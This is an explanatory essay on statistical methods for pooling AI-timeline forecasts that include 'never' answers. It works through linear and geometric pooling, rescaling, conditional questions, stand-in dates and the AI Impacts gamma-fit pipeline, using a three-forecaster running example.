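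Two corrected pools did better still. One narrows each member's forecast around its median before averaging and scored −1.892, and the other bends the pooled curve after averaging and scored −1.886. Gneiting and Ranjan chose the amount of narrowing and bending from 500 earlier cases with known outcomes, which nobody has for the arrival of a machine that can do every job. Such corrections also risk overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the past data as if they were patterns. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reports that linear pooling often outperforms more sophisticated methods for this reason. *Forecast combinations* reports the same for equal weights in averages of single-number forecasts, where their success against theoretically better weights is known as the "forecast combination puzzle".

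Gneiting and Ranjan state the theorem for outcomes that are real numbers, but "never" causes no difficulty. One can relabel a waiting time of t years as t/(1 + t) and put "never" at 1. The order of the outcomes stays the same, so the readings do too. (If the milestone never arrives, the outcome sits on a jump in the curve from 1 − p to 1, and their definition takes a random point on the jump.)

The objection applies differently when forecasters disagree about *whether* the milestone will arrive rather than *when*. Suppose one person is fairly sure of 2035 and another of 2065. The linear pool has a hump at each date, and someone who finds this too wide can move both humps towards 2050. But no date lies halfway between 2035 and "never", so a correction can only change the pooled probability of arrival. If the pooled 77% is too moderate, it should move closer to 0% or 100%, an adjustment that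 forecasters call extremizing.

Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem also covers yes-or-no events, so in principle the 77% could be too close to 50%. In a model by the statistician Satopää and colleagues, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Dietrich and List explain why with a panel of experts who all give 90% to the same event. The group should go above 90% if each expert relied on separate private evidence, because the group then knows more than any member, but it should stay at 90% if they all relied on the same evidence.

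AI forecasters mostly argue from the same public results, which is a reason to leave the average unadjusted. Even when forecasters have private evidence, it isn't obvious whether to adjust the average up or down. Suppose two people start from a shared 50% probability of arrival, look at separate evidence and both end at 80%. Combining their evidence by Bayes' rule gives 94%. If they had started from a shared 90%, both pieces of evidence would count against arrival, and combining them would give 64% (own arithmetic). Moving the 80% average towards 100% would make the forecast worse in the second case. For a milestone with no history of similar cases, people can easily disagree about whether the starting point was 50% or 90%.

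The theorem also assumes that the members are calibrated, which is hard to believe when they disagree completely about whether something will happen. A gives arrival a probability of 100%. If A were calibrated, every event to which A gives 100% would happen, so the group should adopt A's answer and ignore C. Hardly anyone who pools A with C trusts A that much. But if they don't assume A is calibrated, the theorem no longer gives them a reason to think 23% for "never" is too high.

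The two opposed clusters in the AI Impacts answers on FAOL raise the same doubt on a larger scale, since at least one of them must be badly overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan credit the linear pool's success in practice to its tendency to widen forecasts that were too narrow. It seems more likely that the forecasts here are also too narrow, although it will take resolved milestones to show it.

### Multiplying instead of adding

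Critics of the linear pool often propose a geometric mean instead. One version applies it to survival probabilities. The survival probability S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that the milestone has *not* arrived by time t, and the equal-weight rule for three forecasters is

S(t) = [S₁(t) × S₂(t) × S₃(t)]^(1/3)

In survival analysis, the hazard is the rate of arrival at each moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. Summed from today to time t, it gives the cumulative hazard, which equals −ln S(t). Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula shows that the group's cumulative hazard is the plain average of the members'. If all the forecasts are exponential with no probability on "never", this gives the same dates as averaging the rates 1/T. An advantage of this method is that the answer doesn't depend on the starting year.

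In the running example, the pooled median is 11.2 years. The three survival probabilities are then 21%, 64% and 93%, which multiply to 0.125 and so have a geometric mean of 50%. This median is about six years earlier than the linear pool's. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so this method never gives a higher survival probability or a later date than the linear pool.

The second version takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability of arrival by time t divided by the probability of no arrival, F(t)/S(t), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The pooled odds reach 1, or 50%, at 16.9 years, when the members' odds are about 9.4, 0.95 and 0.11. This is close to the linear pool's 17.1 years, but the agreement holds only around the middle of the curve (own arithmetic throughout the table):

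| Rule | 10% date | 30% date | 50% date | 90% date | Never mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 1.8 years | 6.8 years | 17.1 years | none | 23% |
| Geometric mean of survival | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.2 years | 38 years | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.0 years | 9.4 years | 16.9 years | 47 years | 0% |

The last column shows that under the geometric rules, as with averaged rates, A's certainty of arrival erases the never masses of B and C. B's cumulative hazard levels off at about 2.3 and C's at about 0.5, but A's grows without limit, so the average of the three does too. Quantile averaging also fails because of an infinity in the sum, but here the infinity comes from the person who is certain of arrival.

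Small differences in A's opinion also affect the geometric mean of the survival probabilities far too much. If A gave "never" a probability of 1% instead of zero, the group's probability of "never" would be 8.4%. If A gave it 0.1%, the group's would be 3.9%, and at 0.01% it would be 1.8% (own arithmetic). With the linear pool, it would stay between 23% and 24% in every case.

The two geometric rules treat a flat "never" very differently. Under the survival rule, a "never" counts as a 100% survival probability at every date, so including it only dilutes the other forecasts. With 20% of the weight on "never", the pooled median is the date by which the others give a 58% chance of arrival, a little earlier than the linear pool's 62.5% date. With half the weight on "never", the median is the others' 75% date, and even with 90% it is their 99.9% date (own arithmetic). A small minority who are certain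 of arrival can therefore ensure that the pooled forecast has a median. Under the odds rule, one flat "never" has odds of zero, which forces the pooled probability to 0% at every date, however many people disagree. If the group also includes someone whose probability has reached 100%, the rule multiplies zero by infinity and gives no result.

The geometric rules, however, handle new information better. Dietrich and List call a rule externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the members update on shared evidence before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards. Unlike linear pooling, geometric pooling of the probabilities of individual outcomes has this property.

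Suppose 20 years pass and the milestone hasn't arrived. If the three forecasters update separately, their probabilities of "never" become 0%, 22% and 68%, which average 30%. If they pool first and then update the pooled curve, its probability of "never" becomes 50%. When the only news is that the milestone hasn't arrived, averaging hazards gives the same curve whether the forecasters update or pool first (own arithmetic).

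The gap between 30% and 50% is easier to defend than it looks, because updating the pooled curve also updates the weights. A gave only a 6% chance that the wait would last at least 20 years, so A's weight falls from a third to under 5%, and C's rises to 63%. Anyone who averages the three again with equal weights is ignoring the evidence those 20 years gave about A's judgment. Still, a forecasting site that recalculates a linear pool every month should decide in advance whether to update the weights or keep them equal.

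The case for averaging probabilities is clearest for an outsider who must choose between experts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a question and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust, the probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, which is 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. Disagreement about "never" often has this form, because A and C may hold incompatible views of what machines can do.

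Linear pooling also keeps expected costs consistent. Suppose a government wants to know how much of each $100 spent preparing for the milestone will be wasted because the milestone never comes. A expects no waste, B expects $10 and C expects $60. The average is $23, which is also the expected waste under the linear pool. Under either geometric rule, the expected waste is zero.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

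Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of odds for the AI Impacts survey because it is more sensitive than the ordinary mean to extreme answers. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski found this sensitivity attractive in theory, provided that extreme answers reflect stronger evidence and not overconfidence.

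In practice he couldn't use the rule. For nearly every year, many of the respondents' fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that a computer treated them as equal to it, and a single such value determines the pooled result. Rounding also adds a bias towards early arrival, because computers can store numbers very close to 0 but round numbers equally close to 1 up to exactly 1. An extremely confident "yes" can therefore become a certainty when an equally confident "no" would not.

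Better arithmetic would fix the rounding but wouldn't remove the 0% and 100% answers that many respondents typed themselves. At least half of the respondents who were asked for the probability of FAOL within ten years answered 0%. Even for 50 years, the 15th percentile was 0%. People who answered 0% may have meant "very unlikely", but the rule treats their answers as exactly zero.

One remedy is to cap extreme answers, such as by raising everything below 10% to 10% and lowering everything above 90% to 90%. Adamczewski tried several caps and found that the ordinary mean of the probabilities roughly matched the geometric mean of odds capped at about 1 to 10, for both HLMI and FAOL. He thought this cap was extreme, because half of the respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% dates, and it would be odd to ask for those levels and then distrust them. He also thought the choice of cap was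 too subjective, and affected the results too much, to be used for a headline number.

In the running example, the choice of cap strongly affects the pooled probability of "never". A, B and C give probabilities of 100%, 90% and 40% that arrival eventually happens. Capping at 90% changes only A's number, and the geometric mean of odds then leaves 21% for "never". Caps of 99% and 99.9% leave 11% and 5% (own arithmetic). The analyst who picks the cap therefore has more influence on the group's probability of "never" than B does. The 90% cap comes closest to the linear pool's 23%, much as the tight cap did in Adamczewski's data.

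The tightest of these caps moves the median only from 16.9 to 17.1 years. But it also raises every answer below 10% to 10%, so the pooled curve gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by tomorrow, and a forecaster who said "never" is counted as giving it a 10% chance from the first day.

The other way to avoid exact zeros is to pool fitted curves that stay between 0% and 100%. An analyst updating the research group Epoch's review of AI timelines took a newly published set of AGI forecasts and fitted a Gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve for waiting times, to each one. Pooling the curves with the geometric mean of odds gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median of 2043 and a 90% chance by 2104. A Gamma curve always approaches 100%, so fitting it removed any probability the forecasters had given to "never" before their forecasts were pooled.

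## Leaving "never" out, or asking only "when, if it happens"

Fitting a curve that always rises to 100% removes "never" as a side effect, but many researchers remove it on purpose. Some drop the respondents who say "never", some keep everyone but rescale the forecasts to total 100%, and some ask respondents to assume the event will happen. The published results look much the same, a year with a probability, but the years can differ a lot.

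C has no median, so an analyst might drop C and average the probabilities of A and B alone. That average reaches 50% after 8.7 years. If the analyst instead keeps C but rescales C's forecast to exclude "never", C's median becomes 40 years, and the average of all three reaches 50% after 13.2 years. With C's "never" left in, the average reaches 50% after 17.1 years (own arithmetic). Dropping C removes both the 60% that C gave to "never" and the other 40%, which C placed mostly on late dates.

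### Dropping respondents

The best-known example is the poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people: participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They counted 170 responses. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as one that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", which is an easier milestone than the one AI Impacts later gave that name. For each of three probabilities, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

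| Level | "Never" clicks | Years given, if all 170 answered | Published median | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 168 | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 7 | 163 | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% | 28 | 142 | 2075 | 2183 |

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the medians and means. They disclose this beside the counts, but their abstract and conclusion both give 2075 as the date for a 90% chance without mentioning that this excludes about one answer in six.

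Müller and Bostrom didn't need to leave the "never" clicks out of the medians. A median depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" comes after every year. They use this order when they explain that their means are later than their medians because outliers could go as late as the year 5000, followed by "never". With all 170 answers in order, the 90% median lies between the 85th and the 86th, which is at about the 60th percentile of the 142 answers that gave a year, instead of the 50th (own arithmetic). The corrected median is therefore no earlier than 2075 and probably somewhat later. Finding the exact year would require the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom put on a companion website.

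At the 50% level, restoring the seven clicks moves the median by three or four places in a list of 163 forecast years, so it would barely change from 2040. The mean is more sensitive. If the analyst enters 5000 as a stand-in date for each of the 28 clicks at the 90% level, the mean rises from 2183 to about 2647 (own arithmetic). The next section discusses stand-in dates.

These calculations assume that everyone answered every question, but some people may not have. About 30 responses (17.8%) ruled out every research approach, yet only two ticked "never" at the 10% level. Most of the 30 either gave a year for something they thought no method would help to reach, or skipped the dates. If all 30 skipped them, the 28 "never" answers at the 90% level are a fifth of the 140 answers, and the corrected 90% median is at the 63rd percentile of the years given (own arithmetic). The 170 is a count of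 responses, not people, since Müller and Bostrom counted a person twice if they belonged to two of the groups polled.

Dropping the "never" clicks separately at each probability level also means that the three medians come from different groups of people. Anyone who ticked "never" at 50% should have ticked it at 90% too. If they all did, 21 of the 28 people who ticked "never" at 90% gave a year for 50%. These 21 thought the milestone more likely than not, and some may have put its total probability as high as 89%. Their answers counted towards the 50% median of 2040 but were left out of the 90% median of 2075.

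The votes at the AI@50 conference in 2006, which Müller and Bostrom published in the same paper, are simpler because each person chose one answer. On when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, 51 of 110 voters chose an answer within 50 years, 44 chose "More than 50 years" and 15 chose "Never". The middle vote is in "More than 50 years". Without the 15, 95 votes remain, and the middle one is in "Between 26 and 50 years". The other two published questions show how much this depends on where the votes lie (the last two columns are own arithmetic):

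| Question | Votes | "Never" | Middle vote | Middle vote without "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 50 | more than 50 years | more than 50 years |
| Understanding the brain's basic operations | 89 | 19 | 100 years or more | within 50 years |
| Understanding the brain's architecture | 110 | 15 | more than 50 years | 26 to 50 years |

On the simulation question, dropping the 41% of voters who said "never" leaves the middle answer at "More than 50 years", because 50 of the remaining 73 chose it. The true middle date may have moved by centuries, but we can't see that from an open-ended answer. On the architecture question, dropping the 14% who said "never" brings the middle answer within 50 years. The share of people who say "never" is therefore a poor guide to how much dropping them distorts the result.

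Some people who would say "never" don't answer the survey at all. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI research, was a keynote speaker at one of the conferences that Müller and Bostrom drew on, but he refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To see whether they were missing others like him, Müller and Bostrom pressed 11 non-respondents from that conference and 17 from a group of the most-cited authors to reply. Three did. The one from the conference gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, and the two most-cited authors gave dates 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but they called the sample very small. The 25 people who still didn't reply are the most likely to share Dreyfus's view.

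Dropping a "never" is easier to defend when the respondent didn't mean it as a forecast. A respondent may tick the box to reject the definition of the event, or because the form offers no way to say "I don't know". An analyst with written comments can sometimes identify these cases. Without comments, dropping every "never" means assuming that none of them was meant as a forecast.

### Rescaling, and the order of the steps

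Rescaling keeps the respondents and removes only their probability of "never". For one forecaster, it means dividing the curve by the total probability of arrival, F(t)/(1 − p), which gives the conditional forecast G(t). For a group, the analyst can rescale each forecast and then average, or average first and rescale the pool:

rescale, then average: [G_A(t) + G_B(t) + G_C(t)] / 3

average, then rescale: [G_A(t) + 0.9 × G_B(t) + 0.4 × G_C(t)] / 2.3

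The first formula reaches 50% after 13.2 years and the second after about 10 (own arithmetic). Both are earlier than the unconditional 17.1 years because removing "never" can only raise the curves.

The two medians differ because averaging first gives each forecaster a weight proportional to their total probability of arrival. A's weight becomes 43%, B's 39% and C's 17%. C expected the latest dates and has the least weight, so the group's date moves earlier. The order makes no difference if all the forecasters give "never" the same probability.

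Averaging first doesn't always give the earlier date. If A instead gives "never" 60% and C is certain of arrival, rescaling first still gives 13.2 years, but averaging first gives 18.2 (own arithmetic). Samotsvety's forecasts are a small real example. The two forecasters with the earliest medians also stated the largest probabilities of "never", so averaging first would count their early dates slightly less than the others'.

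The choice depends on what the weights are for. Suppose an outsider gives A, B and C equal weights because each seems equally likely to be the one to trust. Learning that the milestone will arrive would be evidence against C, who thought it unlikely, so the outsider should trust C less about everything, including the date. Averaging first makes that adjustment, which is the same updating of weights as in the previous section, when 20 years passed without an arrival.

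But C may doubt arrival because of the risk of war and still know more than A or B about how long the engineering will take. If C is wrong about war, that is little evidence against C's grasp of the engineering and no reason to give C less weight on the date, so rescaling first suits this case. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the analyst rarely knows which case applies, and should probably publish both medians or at least say which step came first.

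With geometric pooling, the order doesn't matter, because the method is what Dietrich and List call externally Bayesian. If the analyst multiplies the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, takes the cube root and rescales, the median is 10.3 years in either order (own arithmetic). Averaging the three conditional dates gives 20 years, which is later than the linear pool's *unconditional* median. So if two sources pool differently, a reader who compares a conditional date from one with an unconditional date from the other can get even the direction of the effect of conditioning wrong.

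### Cutting at a horizon

Many analysts rescale to the probability of arrival by a stated year instead of the probability of arrival at any date. With a horizon of H years, they throw away everything after H and divide what is left by F(H). The result is a forecast of the date given arrival by H, and it depends heavily on H (own arithmetic throughout):

| Horizon | Average probability of arrival by then | Average, then rescale | Rescale, then average |
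|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 47% | 4.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 20 years | 53% | 5.8 years | 6.9 years |
| 50 years | 68% | 8.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 100 years | 74% | 9.5 years | 12.5 years |
| none | 77% | 10 years | 13.2 years |

With a 15-year horizon, the group gives the milestone a less than even chance of arriving within the window, so its unconditional median is after the horizon. The rescaled forecast still has a median inside the window, at 4.9 years, because any forecast cut off at 15 years has a median below 15.

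C's forecast changes the most. C gives an 88% probability that the milestone will not arrive within 20 years. Cutting the forecast off at 20 years and rescaling it gives a median of 9.1 years. A 15-year cutoff gives 7.0 years, and a ten-year cutoff gives 4.8 (own arithmetic). Each median is a little under half the horizon because C's curve rises almost evenly over such short periods, and an even rise puts the median in the middle of the window. The median therefore depends mostly on the chosen horizon and reflects almost nothing of C's opinion about the date.

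A far horizon distorts the median much less, because forecasters place most of their arrival probability before it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050, for example, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. That condition makes the question narrower than "when, if ever?", and a panel with the same beliefs would give a later year if it assumed arrival by 2200 instead.

### Conditions written into the question

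If the question states a condition, respondents have to do the rescaling themselves. Suppose again that 25 of C's 60 points for "never" stand for a catastrophe, and that the question tells everyone to assume there won't be one. If A and B don't change their answers, the linear pool's median moves from 17.1 to 16.2 years. The average of the dates, which had no finite value before, becomes 61 years because C now has a median of 160 years (own arithmetic). A small change in wording can therefore determine whether an average of dates exists, while barely changing an average of probabilities.

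This calculation also assumes that C applies the condition correctly, and even professional forecasters can lose track of a condition. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes dates for several milestones, including the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI developer would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. In an appendix to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the forecasters wrote that they had not been clear about whether they were predicting actual arrival dates or dates assuming nothing slowed the technology down. Their supplementary materials implied that they had adjusted for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns.

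Their condition since August 2026, "as fast as is technically feasible", is a sensible fix, but it makes new dates harder to compare with earlier ones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. If a forecaster had included some chance of regulation in the spring and removed it in August, their date would have moved earlier without any news about AI.

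Arrival is still uncertain even on the condition that nobody tries to slow things down. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the group's model put the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 too high, at nearly 90%, and lowered it to 80%. His other 20% covers arrival after that date or never.

The group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), has drawn much more attention. In November 2026, they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

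The November condition differs slightly from the August one. A war that destroyed chip factories would keep progress below what is technically feasible without being a deliberate slowdown. A respondent who took the wording literally would include the possibility of such a war in the November forecast but not in the August one. The forecasters may well have meant the same thing both times, and for dates only a year away the difference is probably small.

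Most of their methods would leave little room for "never" even without the condition, because they extend a trend until it crosses a threshold. A straight-line extension of the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, and an exponential extension of how much staff said AI was speeding them up gave mid-2028. A line that keeps rising eventually crosses the threshold, so such a method can produce a date but not a probability that the trend stops first.

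They also used conditioning in a different sense, on evidence about the current pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speedup of 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in these the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures the first filter had kept.

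Mathematically, this filtering is the same as cutting a forecast and rescaling it. But METR believes the speedup has already happened. If METR is right, filtering on it makes the forecast better informed, and the result is still a forecast of what will happen. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" concerns events that nobody has observed yet, so rescaling for it produces a forecast that applies only if no such slowdown occurs.

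### "Given that" and "if we made sure that"

A conditional forecast can mislead even a reader who remembers the condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional questions. People who ask what will happen if a party wins an election usually want to know what its victory would *cause*, but the conditional probability doesn't measure that.

A simple case shows how large the gap can be for AI dates. Suppose the remaining problems are equally likely to be easy, which puts the milestone two years away, or hard, which puts it ten years away. If they are easy, warning signs appear quickly and governments step in to slow progress 80% of the time, compared with 20% if they are hard. The problems are then easy in only 20% of the futures without a slowdown, so the probability of arrival within two years, *given* no slowdown, is 20%. If governments bound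 themselves in advance never to intervene, it would be 50% (own arithmetic).

The phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" seems to call for the 50%, since it concerns what the technology allows. "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" could mean either. Conditions about catastrophes have the same problem. One of the Samotsvety forecasters thought that more advanced AI would make a catastrophe more likely. Someone with that view should give later dates when asked to assume no catastrophe, because a future without one is more likely to be one in which AI advanced slowly. Few respondents are likely to work this out before answering.

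AI forecasting systems have had trouble with conditional questions too. According to Astral Codex Ten, they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept.

### When a conditional date is the right one

Lifland and colleagues used their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A conditional date suits that purpose because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what happens if it doesn't. If the government does slow AI down and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition didn't hold. An unconditional forecast would be awkward because it would have to include the chance that the government takes the advice.

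A conditional date also suits engineers building a safeguard that matters only if the machine exists, because they want to know how much time they have in the futures where their work is needed. And it helps when technical experts disagree about politics, since a shared condition lets them compare only their views of the technology.

A conditional date is the wrong one for someone choosing a pension or a career, because they have to live with what happens whether or not the condition holds. They need the unconditional probability, which is the conditional probability multiplied by the chance that the condition holds, plus the probability that the event happens and the condition doesn't hold. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, gives 20% to a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown would rule out 2027. The unconditional probability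 is 60% × 80% = 48% (own arithmetic), which is below even odds although the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed.

Some public disagreements may amount to no more than this. Responding to the November update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and presented this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He attached no condition to the number, and said that coordinated limits or a pause would make the timelines longer. He and Lifland and colleagues could hold identical views if his figure allows for such limits or a pause, but if it doesn't, they disagree about the technology.

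The condition tends to disappear as a forecast spreads. Lifland and colleagues put it in parentheses in the body of their post but left it out of the full title, which includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.) Kokotajlo's own announcement, as thezvi reproduces it, had no condition either, so Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) didn't remove one when it quoted him as saying that the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all".

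Imagining a bet is a quick way to tell a conditional forecast from an unconditional one. As Astral Codex Ten notes, a prediction market on a conditional question has to refund bets if the condition isn't met. A forecast is conditional if the forecaster would expect a refund after a government-ordered pause, and unconditional if they would expect to lose the stake. With the numbers above, the forecaster should take an even-odds bet on 2027 if it comes with a refund, and refuse it otherwise.

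A bet on the date conditional on arrival is refunded if the milestone never arrives. B's conditional median is 15 years, and it would still be 15 years if B gave "never" 90% instead of 10%.

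## Replacing "never" with a number or a fitted curve

An analyst who doesn't want to drop "never" answers or condition them away can enter a finite date for each one and carry on as usual. With a stand-in date in the data, the average exists again. For C's missing median, the analyst might enter 75 years, which is roughly the end of the century, or 1,000 years, or the 100 million years that AI Impacts used in its 2023 survey. A's median is still 5 years and B's 17.5 (own arithmetic):

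| Stand-in for C's median | Mean of the three medians |
|---|---|
| 75 years | 33 years |
| 1,000 years | 341 years |
| 100 million years | 33 million years |

The analyst, not the forecasters, chooses the number that determines the result. If a share s of the group says "never" and the analyst substitutes a stand-in of X years, those answers contribute s × X years to the mean, and X can be anything. C would reject even the mildest of the three stand-ins, because it gives C a 50% probability of arrival within 75 years, while C's own figure is 29%.

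The median date stays at 17.5 years with any of the three stand-ins, because they are all later than the middle answer.

### The AI Impacts pipeline

The best-known surveys of AI researchers also turn "never" into a number, but they don't average the dates. Grace and colleagues describe three steps for the 2023 survey.

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For HLMI, half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years.
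2. A computer fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. The curve has one parameter for its shape and one for its scale along the date axis. The exponential curves of the running example are gamma curves with a shape of 1.
3. The analysts average the fitted curves year by year, which is the linear pool, and read off the date at which the average reaches 50%.

For HLMI, 1,714 people answered, and the pooled curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The median had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 median differed by answer format, at 17 years away for people who gave dates and 34 years for people who gave probabilities.

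Some respondents who were asked for a number of years typed "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues changed these answers to 100,000,000 years and report that the analysis was insensitive to the value of this bound. The stand-in determined the result in the table above, but it mattered little here because such answers were very rare and the gamma fit mostly ignores them.

The raw averages suggest that "never" answers were rare. In the raw data that Adamczewski tabulated, the mean 90% date for HLMI was 457,000 years. If the stand-ins of 100 million years account for nearly all of that mean, dividing it by 100 million gives the share of "never" answers, which is about 0.5%, or about four of the roughly 857 people who gave dates. The same calculation for full automation of labor, where about 387 people gave dates, yields 2.0 people at the 10% level, 3.0 at 50% and 3.9 at 90% (own arithmetic).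 Results so close to whole numbers suggest that the huge means come almost entirely from a handful of people and one number that the analysts picked. With a stand-in of 10,000 years, the four HLMI answers would have added about 46 years to the mean instead of 457,000. Adamczewski published the source data with his code, so readers can check these counts.

The mean for the 50% date of HLMI was only 1,310 years. A single stand-in for "never" would have raised it by more than 100,000 years, so apparently nobody gave that answer for the 50% date.

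Four people out of 1,714 can't move a linear pool far. Even if their curves jumped from 0% to 100%, the pooled probability would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which would move a pooled date near 2047 by about half a year at most (own arithmetic).

The 0.5% figure probably understates how many AI researchers doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. In Müller and Bostrom's older and somewhat different poll, which had a box marked "never", about one in six answers at the 90% level was "never". As Adamczewski notes, the AI Impacts respondents entered their answers in text fields, and it may not have occurred to many of them that they could type a word. Grace and colleagues also removed non-numerical answers that had no unambiguous meaning, some of which may have expressed doubt in other words. The people who gave probabilities for fixed years could not answer "never".

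AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of the survey. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, researchers answered it in December 2024, the results came out in September 2026, and the HLMI median is now 2042. Portfolio's note on the method covers the invitations and the response rate, but not how "never" answers were coded. Still, the median moved five years from 2047, about ten times the largest shift that four people could have caused. A change in the coding could therefore explain the move only if "never" answers had become much more common.

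### What the gamma fit does to a "never"

Suppose a respondent answers "20 years" for a 10% chance that the event has happened, "60 years" for a 50% chance, and "never" for a 90% chance. These answers imply a probability somewhere between 10% and 50% that it never happens.

After the substitution, the three points are 20 years at 10%, 60 years at 50% and 100 million years at 90%. The computer looks for the gamma curve F that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

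(F(20) − 0.1)² + (F(60) − 0.5)² + (F(100,000,000) − 0.9)²

A gamma curve with a shape of 2.14 and a scale of 33 years goes exactly through the first two points. It is practically at 100% by the third, at 100 million years, so its error there is 0.1 and the sum of squared errors is 0.01. No other gamma curve does better. To beat 0.01, a curve would have to be below 20% at 20 years and above 40% at 60 years, and any gamma curve that rises that steeply is practically at 100% within a few thousand years (own arithmetic).

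The respondent said the probability would *never* reach 90%, but the fitted curve reaches 90% after 135 years and 99% after 228. The pipeline therefore turns "never" into a date in the 22nd century.

Stand-ins of 500 years, 1,000 years and 100 million years all produce the same fit here, with the same error of 0.1 at the third point, because the fitted curve is so close to 100% after 500 years. The fit discards the "never" whatever number is entered for it. This explains why the choice of number didn't affect the result for HLMI, where all of the "never" answers seem to have been at the 90% level.

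A "never" at the 50% level has a very different effect. C would have given 16.6 years for 10% and typed "never" twice, and the data would then say that C reaches both 50% and 90% in exactly 100 million years. The best a curve can do with two different probabilities on one date is to go halfway between them, at 70%. A gamma curve can match 10% at 16.6 years and 70% at 100 million years, but only with a very small shape parameter, which makes it shoot up at the start and then creep. Had C been in the other half of the sample and given honest probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, the fit would have been excellent over those years and then carried on to 100%. The table compares the two fits with C's actual beliefs (own arithmetic):

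| Arrival within | C's own curve | Gamma fitted to C's dates | Gamma fitted to C's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| 50 years | 23% | 11% | 24% |
| 100 years | 33% | 13% | 40% |
| 1,000 years | 40% | 17% | 98% |

So the same person can enter the pool as giving the milestone a 17% chance in the next thousand years or as nearly certain of it, depending on which version of the question they happened to get. In the last column, C even has a median, about 140 years away.

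The number that replaces "never" also affects the curve fitted to C's dates. If it were 1,000 years instead of 100 million, C's probability of arrival within 100 years would be 25% instead of 13%. In the 2023 data, this choice could have affected only the roughly three people who typed "never" at the 50% level for full automation of labor.

When all three forecasters give dates, the pipeline's median for the running example is about a month later than the linear pool's 17.1 years (own arithmetic). The fitted curves for B and C each pass through a stated point close to 17 years, so they can't be far wrong there. Further out, B's curve is too high because it leaves out the 10% for "never", while C's stays much too low, and the two errors partly cancel. The pooled probability of arrival within a thousand years is 72% with the fitting and 77% without it.

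The HLMI median of 2047 is protected in the same way. It was 24 years away when people answered, and half of them had given probabilities for dates up to 40 years away. A date such as 2110, when the pooled HLMI curve reaches 80%, has much less support. Every gamma curve reaches 100%, so the pooled curve must eventually reach 80%, even if respondents on average give "never" a probability above 20%.

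### Other errors and other curves

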